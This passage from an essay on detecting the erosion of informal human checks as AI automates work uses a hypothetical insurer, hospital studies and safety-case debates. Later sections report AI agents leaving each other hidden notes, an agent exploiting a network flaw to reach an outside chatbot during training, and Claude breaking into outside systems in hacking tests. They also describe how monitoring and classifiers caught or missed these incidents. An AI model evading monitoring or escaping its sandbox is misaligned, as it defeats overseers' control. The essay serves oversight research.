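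Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting on how companies automate AI research, perhaps combining the figures for the whole industry. Their suggested topics include attempts by AI systems to subvert the research and the use of AI in high-stakes decisions. The confidentiality would mainly protect companies' secrets. To do for AI staff what NASA's system does for pilots, a government would have to accept reports directly from employees and protect those employees from their employers, whom they may have more reason to fear than the regulator.

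### What safety-climate surveys predict

Safety-climate questionnaires ask staff how seriously their organisation takes safety, especially when it conflicts with getting work done. The scores are only loosely related to accidents. In a 2010 meta-analysis, *Safety climate and injuries*, Jeremy Beus and colleagues estimated a correlation of about −0.24 between an organisation's safety climate and its later injuries. Squared, this means climate would account for about 6% of the variation in injuries. Past injuries predicted climate scores slightly better than climate scores predicted later injuries, so a low score may partly reflect accidents that everyone already knows about.

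Scores can be more strongly related to how people work. *Enhancing hospital safety*, a 2025 study, found a path coefficient of 0.62 between safety climate and safety performance. A path coefficient measures the strength of a link in a statistical model, with zero meaning no link. But this result doesn't establish that improving the climate would improve performance. In any survey where people rate both their workplace and their own conduct, their mood can affect both answers.

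The insurer could also get a good safety climate score after losing an informal check. Its engineers might have stopped asking colleagues about odd results because an AI model answers faster, and still correctly report that their managers care about safety.

### Asking about the checks themselves

A staff survey could ask about informal checks directly, but its designers have to think of it. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire from the company's 2025 staff study, has 24 questions, mostly about how much employees use AI, how it affects their output, and how much work they could delegate to it. None asks how often people consult colleagues, doubt a result or catch an error. The company could add a few questions such as these:

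- In the past five working days, how often did you ask a colleague about a result that looked wrong or too good?
- Did the most recent of those conversations change what you did?
- When did you last hold back a piece of work because of a doubt you couldn't yet explain?
- Whom would you ask about something strange in another team's system?

People can answer these questions from recent events, whereas almost anyone would say yes to "Do you check your work carefully?" The company could verify some answers to the last question by asking whether the person named knows the system. It should also repeat the survey rather than rely on people's memories of earlier habits. Anthropic asked employees to estimate how much they had used AI 12 months earlier, and people would probably find it even harder to remember how often they had asked a colleague something.

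A small company may have too few staff to detect a change. If the share who asked a colleague in the past week fell from 60% to 45%, the company would need about 173 people in each of two separate samples to detect the fall reliably, according to the formula used earlier for planted faults. It would usually need fewer if the same people answered both times.

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked about an informal check. They surveyed developers at a large software company in July and August 2026, after interviewing 24 others to find out what to ask. Of the 322 who answered questions about how review had changed, 44% agreed that code authors now discussed the design of a change with them less in advance, and 20% disagreed.

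The interviews suggested a reason. With AI, a developer can quickly prototype and try out a design without discussing it first. Some teams now review the design together with the code, so the conversation may have moved to a later stage. In the survey, 71% said that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. An objection raised during code review comes after the author has built something, though AI also makes it easier to start again. Newman and colleagues did not measure whether these later discussions catch as many bad designs. Only about 9% of the people they invited took part, and these participants were comparing the present with their memories.

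### Watching people work

Surveys can cover only checks their designers have already thought of. To find others, researchers watch people work and write down everything they do, including what staff consider too ordinary to mention. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) drew on 239 hours of watching 26 nurses at nine hospitals. The researchers looked for errors, meaning tasks that staff did wrongly or unnecessarily, and for problems that interrupted the work, such as missing supplies.

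In one case, staff had prepared a patient for a colonoscopy before the specialist's review. The specialist decided that the patient was not a suitable candidate and cancelled the procedure. The review prevented an unnecessary examination, but the hospital had already spent a good deal of money on the preparation, and the patient had already endured the discomfort. A record showing only a cancelled appointment would not have shown that the review came too late to prevent this expense and discomfort.

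The researchers saw 194 failures, about one every 74 minutes, and most were problems. Nurses usually dealt with a problem themselves and carried on, for example by fetching linen from another ward. This helped the patient in front of them, but the people who could have fixed the cause often never heard about it. A manager who relied on reports would have missed both the problems and the nurses' workarounds.

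An observer at the insurer could spend two days a quarter with the engineers, noting each time someone paused, reread a result or asked a question. Comparing the notes with the company's records would show which of these events went unrecorded. But people may behave differently when watched. At the National Academies workshop, Tara Behrend of Michigan State University described students in an AI-based surgical training programme who performed unnaturally because they feared that the system would record their mistakes. The observer should therefore visit often enough for people to get used to being watched, and should not report individuals' mistakes to their manager.

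### "What did you nearly do?"

An observer may see an engineer stop typing without knowing why. An interviewer can ask, "What did you nearly do?" This question makes people think of a particular occasion, so it works better than "How do you prevent errors?", which they may answer by reciting the official procedure. It can also reveal an error that left no record because somebody stopped in time. The interviewer can then ask what seemed wrong, who or what helped, and which later check would have caught the error.

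Suppose the insurer asks ten engineers this question every two weeks, and in a year they describe 60 occasions. A lower total the next year would be hard to interpret, because engineers might be making fewer mistakes, failing to notice them or getting tired of the interviews. The share of errors that a colleague helped to stop is more useful. If it falls from half to a tenth, engineers are relying on something else, perhaps an AI model or the release test, and the insurer can investigate whether that works as well.

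The stories need checking, because people may exaggerate how close they came to disaster or how cleverly they avoided it. An interviewer could look at the abandoned draft and talk separately to the colleague who helped. Small events are also easy to forget, so the interviewer should ask about the past few days rather than the past year.

A different kind of interview tests whether people understand the work they are responsible for. Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors select pieces of AI research and, at short notice, ask the people who did each one to explain it without help from AI. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits. No laboratory had tried these audits at the time of the proposal, so it is uncertain how consistently auditors would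 grade the answers. People may also understand their work well and still not ask anyone else about it.

### Cost, delay, gaming and intrusion

The methods differ in what they demand of a company and its staff. These are rough judgements, and a good deal depends on how a company uses each method:

| Method | Cost | Time needed to see a trend | Ease of gaming | Intrusion on staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
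| Records | Low after setting up | Weeks or months | Easy, for example by adding empty comments | Low for team totals, high for individual timings or private messages |
| Near-miss reports | Moderate, since someone must read and answer them | Months or years | Easy, by staying silent or reporting trivia | Low if voluntary and confidential |
| Surveys | Low | Six months or more between rounds | Easy, by giving the answers managers want | Low if anonymous |
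| Observation and interviews | High | A year or more, though the first visit may reveal unknown checks | Harder, because interviewers can ask for details | High |

The insurer could start with a dozen interviews to learn which checks its engineers rely on, and then choose two or three records to follow. If the interviews showed that most serious mistakes surfaced in conversations with the claims department, the insurer could count how many releases involved such a conversation, and each quarter ask a few of the claims staff involved whether the conversations had changed anything. Counting comments in the review software would then be a poor way to watch for erosion. The insurer should keep these figures out of bonuses, or engineers may start having the conversations just to record them.

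## What happens when an informal check is made formal or automated

Once the insurer knows which conversations catch errors, its managers will probably want to guarantee them. They could add a box to the release form that reads "I have discussed this change with a colleague", or buy software that examines every change so that nobody has to remember to ask. Either remedy might save a check that would otherwise gradually disappear. But employees might tick the box without having the conversation, and the software might do only the part of the check that someone thought to describe.

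### The surgical checklist

Hospitals have tried making informal checks formal on a very large scale. In 2009 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist for surgical teams to go through aloud. Some items are facts that anyone can verify, such as the patient's identity or the number of swabs. Others turn an informal check into a rule by having the team talk to each other. For example, team members introduce themselves by name, and the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each mention anything that worries them.

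Haynes and colleagues found in 2009 that after eight hospitals adopted the checklist, deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*. Ontario then encouraged all its hospitals to adopt it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

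If deaths in Ontario had fallen by the same proportion as in the eight hospitals, the rate would have dropped to about 0.38%, or over 300 fewer deaths per 100,000 operations. Chance would almost never hide a drop that large. But a smaller benefit is still possible, because the Ontario result is compatible with anything from a fall of about a fifth in the odds of death to a rise of 3%. The observed drop of 60 deaths per 100,000 operations, if real, would be well worth a few minutes per operation.

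One explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without doing what they described. Ontario's hospitals reported almost perfect compliance, but The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* questions this, citing an editorial by Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health. Nobody measured how often staff used the checklist properly. If proper use cuts deaths by 47%, as in the eight hospitals, and the checklist caused all of Ontario's fall of about 8%, staff would have used it properly in only about 18% of operations.

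The eight hospitals may also have changed their culture when they introduced the checklist, and Patient Safety Solutions describes a debate over which of the two reduced the harm. Later studies don't settle this. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 25 of them, found that hospitals often introduced teamwork training at the same time as the checklist.

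The early results may also have overstated the checklist's effect. Haynes and colleagues compared the same hospitals before and after the checklist was introduced, so their results would have included the effect of anything else that improved in the meantime. Only four of the 25 studies in the review had a control group from the same period. Ontario's hospitals may also have had less to gain. None of the studies in developed nations found a significant fall in deaths, while 75% of those in developing nations did. Many Canadian nurses were probably counting swabs and asking about allergies long before the checklist required it.

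Evidence from Scotland counts against that last explanation. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* summarises a study of Scotland's national patient safety programme that associated the checklist with a 36.6% relative reduction in surgical deaths, with no similar improvement among non-surgical patients. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a wider programme and the researchers followed the results for years, so the rest of the programme may have caused some of the reduction. The insurer's box would be much more like a form introduced on its own, and I would expect little from it unless managers also made time for the conversation.

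### When the count becomes a target

Suppose the managers also count how many objections each team raises. Teams that raise more objections catch more faults, as long as people object because they doubt something. But the economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, while writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control.

Suppose engineers raise 40 objections a year and 20 turn out to be right. If managers set a target of 80, the engineers can reach it by adding 40 complaints about the wording of comments, which take a minute each and express no real doubt. There are still only 20 good objections. If the managers have time to follow up only 40 and can't tell which are serious, counting the objections has made the check worse, because they will find about ten faults instead of 20.

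Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, says that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more they will distort both the number and the activity behind it. Engineers who have read dozens of empty objections may start to dismiss all of them, including the next real one. A compulsory pause could be distorted too. If software held every change for an hour, the record would show a pause each time, but the engineers would spend that hour on other work.

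Targets sometimes keep useful work going. At Texas City, staff completed fewer process safety tasks after BP stopped counting them towards bonuses. It is also easier to verify that someone fixed a fault found in an audit than that someone had a doubt. The share of planted faults that engineers catch is harder to fake than the number of objections they write, because to fake it they would need somebody to tell them where the faults are.

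### Audit rituals and safety clutter

Once a rule is written down, someone usually checks that people follow it. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that these audits can become rituals. Auditors can rarely inspect all the work, so they inspect the organisation's systems for controlling the work. The organisation responds by producing records that are easy to inspect. Everyone feels reassured when the organisation passes, although the auditors may have learned little about the work. If an auditor at the insurer asked for proof that engineers discuss their changes, the managers would hand over a thousand ticked boxes as evidence.

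Rae, Provan and colleagues (2018) use the term "safety clutter" for procedures and paperwork that people carry out in the name of safety but that don't make the work safer. Some of it duplicates other procedures. Some applies a rule meant for dangerous jobs to harmless ones, or specifies a task in more detail than it needs. Clutter tends to build up because a manager can easily justify adding a form after an accident, while anyone who removes a form risks being blamed for the next accident.

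Clutter also takes time from other checks. If the insurer's release form takes 15 minutes per change and the team ships 20 changes a week, the form takes five hours a week, half the time the engineers' conversations took. An engineer with a deadline may make up that time by skipping the conversation that the form was supposed to protect.

It is hard to prove that a procedure is clutter, though, because a form that catches one serious error every five years will look useless in almost any week, just as the informal check did. The insurer would need the same kind of evidence to judge either.

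### Safety cases and staged reviews

AI companies added a good deal of formal procedure in 2026, besides Amazon's disputed sign-off rule. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff and public release. A model must pass a safety review before each new stage, according to the summary in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. At the second stage, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, which OpenAI regards as a large change in risk.

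Some of the new rules give employees an official way to act on informal checks. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and if people disagree, the company's safety advisory group decides. An employee who saw agents leaving each other notes could now propose publishing the incident, but would still have to judge it worth reporting.

OpenAI also wants written safety cases for frontier training. British nuclear engineers have used such documents since 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare that tradition with what AI researchers have proposed. They warn of "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. They mainly object that AI safety cases rely too much on tests of a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development,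 and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence.

They also criticise earlier work for implying that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable AI systems. They suspect these arguments matter more as systems become more capable and opaque, because such systems depend more on the people around them. If they are right, a safety case should include evidence that staff still question good results and report oddities. OpenAI's guidelines partly address the main complaint, because they apply during training and not just before release. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

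There is little public evidence yet of what these measures achieve, but the response times for one incident are known. On 20 September, an agent in a training exercise exploited a flaw in the network's address system to send a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. Detection was much faster than in the early summer, when agents left each other notes for about two weeks before a team saw any. But one detected breach doesn't show how many others the monitoring misses, and an outside connection may be easier to detect than a note.

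OpenAI says it can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. This doesn't include the time people take to decide. In September, the stop came more than two hours after a person first looked. OpenAI has since removed this wait for similar breaches by making the system stop the job automatically when monitoring detects an internet connection. A person would still need to judge an ambiguous alert like the one in June.

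### Outsiders who check the argument

A company that writes its own safety argument may find it too convincing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight numbered claims to make the company's case on misalignment, meaning models that act on aims their developers didn't intend, so the METR researchers who reviewed it could say which parts they doubted. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), they agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

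A dashboard would probably record this as a successful external review. The difference matters because limited ability is a reason that stops applying as the models improve.

The review had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. Some of Anthropic's claims are also hard to test from a document. To challenge the claim that the company has considered the right threats, for example, a reviewer has to think of a threat the report leaves out. The report also lists code review among the measures that can block harm, so part of its argument depends on how carefully someone reads the code changes.

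METR had much more access for its next review, which covered the automation of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily check this judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. The motive is reasonable, but readers now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

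These reviews appear to be more than a ritual, because reviewers have disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR had already said that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. But nothing published shows that any of these reviews has delayed a model or changed the daily work of Anthropic's staff.

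The most concrete effect of outside reviews so far came from preparing for one. In July, Anthropic had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude broke into outside systems during hacking tests, and disclosed three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling files for METR, the company discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. METR hadn't asked about those transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

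### When AI writes the first draft

Safety documents take a long time to write, so companies have a reason to let AI write the first draft. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that such a draft can narrow what reviewers look for. In the paper's example of a robot that cares for elderly people at home, an AI might list sensible hazards such as mechanical failures and collisions. An engineer who starts from this list will spend most of the time checking it, and may never ask how someone with dementia would react to the robot's warning signal.

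Siddique turns this into a simple model. An engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. When the engineer reads the AI's draft first, three things reduce the chance of finding what it missed. The draft's framing puts 20% of the possibilities out of view, only 30% of the effort goes into looking beyond the draft, and the engineer drops 30% of the findings that the AI didn't share. Managers who have seen how fast the AI works also cut the time by 40%. The share of hazards found is then

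0.65 + 0.35 × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85) = 0.68

so the engineer and the AI together do worse than the engineer alone. If the engineer makes a list first and the AI then looks for gaps, the model gives 90%.

Siddique says openly that nobody has measured these numbers in safety work. The comparison is also less fair than it looks, because the 90% assumes that the engineer who goes first keeps all the time. Putting other values into the same formulas gives a more complicated picture:

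| | AI drafts first | Engineer goes first |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds 65%, full time | 70% | 90% |
| AI finds 65%, time cut by 40% | 68% | 67% |
| AI finds 95%, full time | 96% | 92% |

When the time is cut, the better order has no advantage. With a very good AI, the other order becomes better, given the model's assumptions that engineers reject 30% of the AI's suggestions and that their own list narrows the AI's search. The paper also misstates the point at which an AI draft stops doing harm. It gives this as the AI finding 74% of the hazards, but its own formula gives about 84%.

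There is some evidence that AI help can make people perform worse. Siddique cites a 2023 field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Today's models can do far more, and the experiment didn't test whether seeing an AI draft narrows people's search for hazards. A company could test this cheaply by giving engineers a system with 20 known hazards, showing half the engineers an AI draft that lists 12 of them, and counting how many of the other eight each group finds.

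### Handing over the whole check

If a draft narrows what reviewers look for, one option is to take people out of the review entirely. This makes sense for some tasks, such as screening an agent's commands, where Anthropic's classifier did far better than human testers.

Automated checks fail differently, though, because the software keeps running. According to a blog post about the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a gap in a classifier that it had failed to notice for eleven months. The gap led Anthropic to revise its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. On a dashboard, such a failure would appear as fewer blocked requests, which could just as well mean fewer dangerous ones.

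An automated check can fail without anyone noticing, which is a reason to test it rather than to keep using people, who can fail unnoticed too. Suppose a gap affects 10% of the requests a classifier should stop, and a team sends the classifier 20 varied test requests a week. The team has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of missing the gap for one week and about a 0.02% chance of missing it for four. The tests can find the gap only if they include the affected kind of request, and whoever writes them could easily forget the same thing that the classifier's designers forgot.

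People also do things that nobody put in the specification, as Robodebt's compliance officers and the second person in Uber's test cars did. Testing the replacement against its specification won't reveal that this work is no longer being done.

### Before removing a check

The insurer could avoid most of this guesswork by running the old and new checks side by side for a year before dropping either. Suppose that an AI reviewer and a colleague separately examine all 1,040 changes, and that 52 of them turn out to be faulty:

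| | AI caught it | AI missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague caught it | 26 | 4 |
| Colleague missed it | 19 | 3 |

The AI was the better reviewer, catching 45 faults to the colleagues' 30, but removing the colleagues would mean missing the four faults that only they caught. If the conversations take 520 hours a year, that is 130 hours for each of these four faults. That may be too much time to spend finding a wrong opening hour, and very little for finding a rule that wrongly refuses claims. The insurer should also read the four cases. If they all involve how customers behave, it could keep the conversations only for changes that customers will see. A pattern in just four cases could be chance, so it should keep checking a sample of the other changes.

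A side-by-side trial counts only faults in the changes under review. To find out what else the conversations do, someone would have to watch a few of them and ask both people afterwards what they learned. If the conversations also spread knowledge through the team, as reviews did at Microsoft, the insurer needs another way to spread it.

Managers should also decide in advance who will test the replacement and what result would make them bring the old check back. Bringing it back may be hard, because engineers who haven't questioned a colleague's results for two years may have lost the habit, and some of those who knew what to ask will have left. The insurer could stop the conversations in one team first, so that people in the other teams still know how to do the check if the replacement turns out to be worse.
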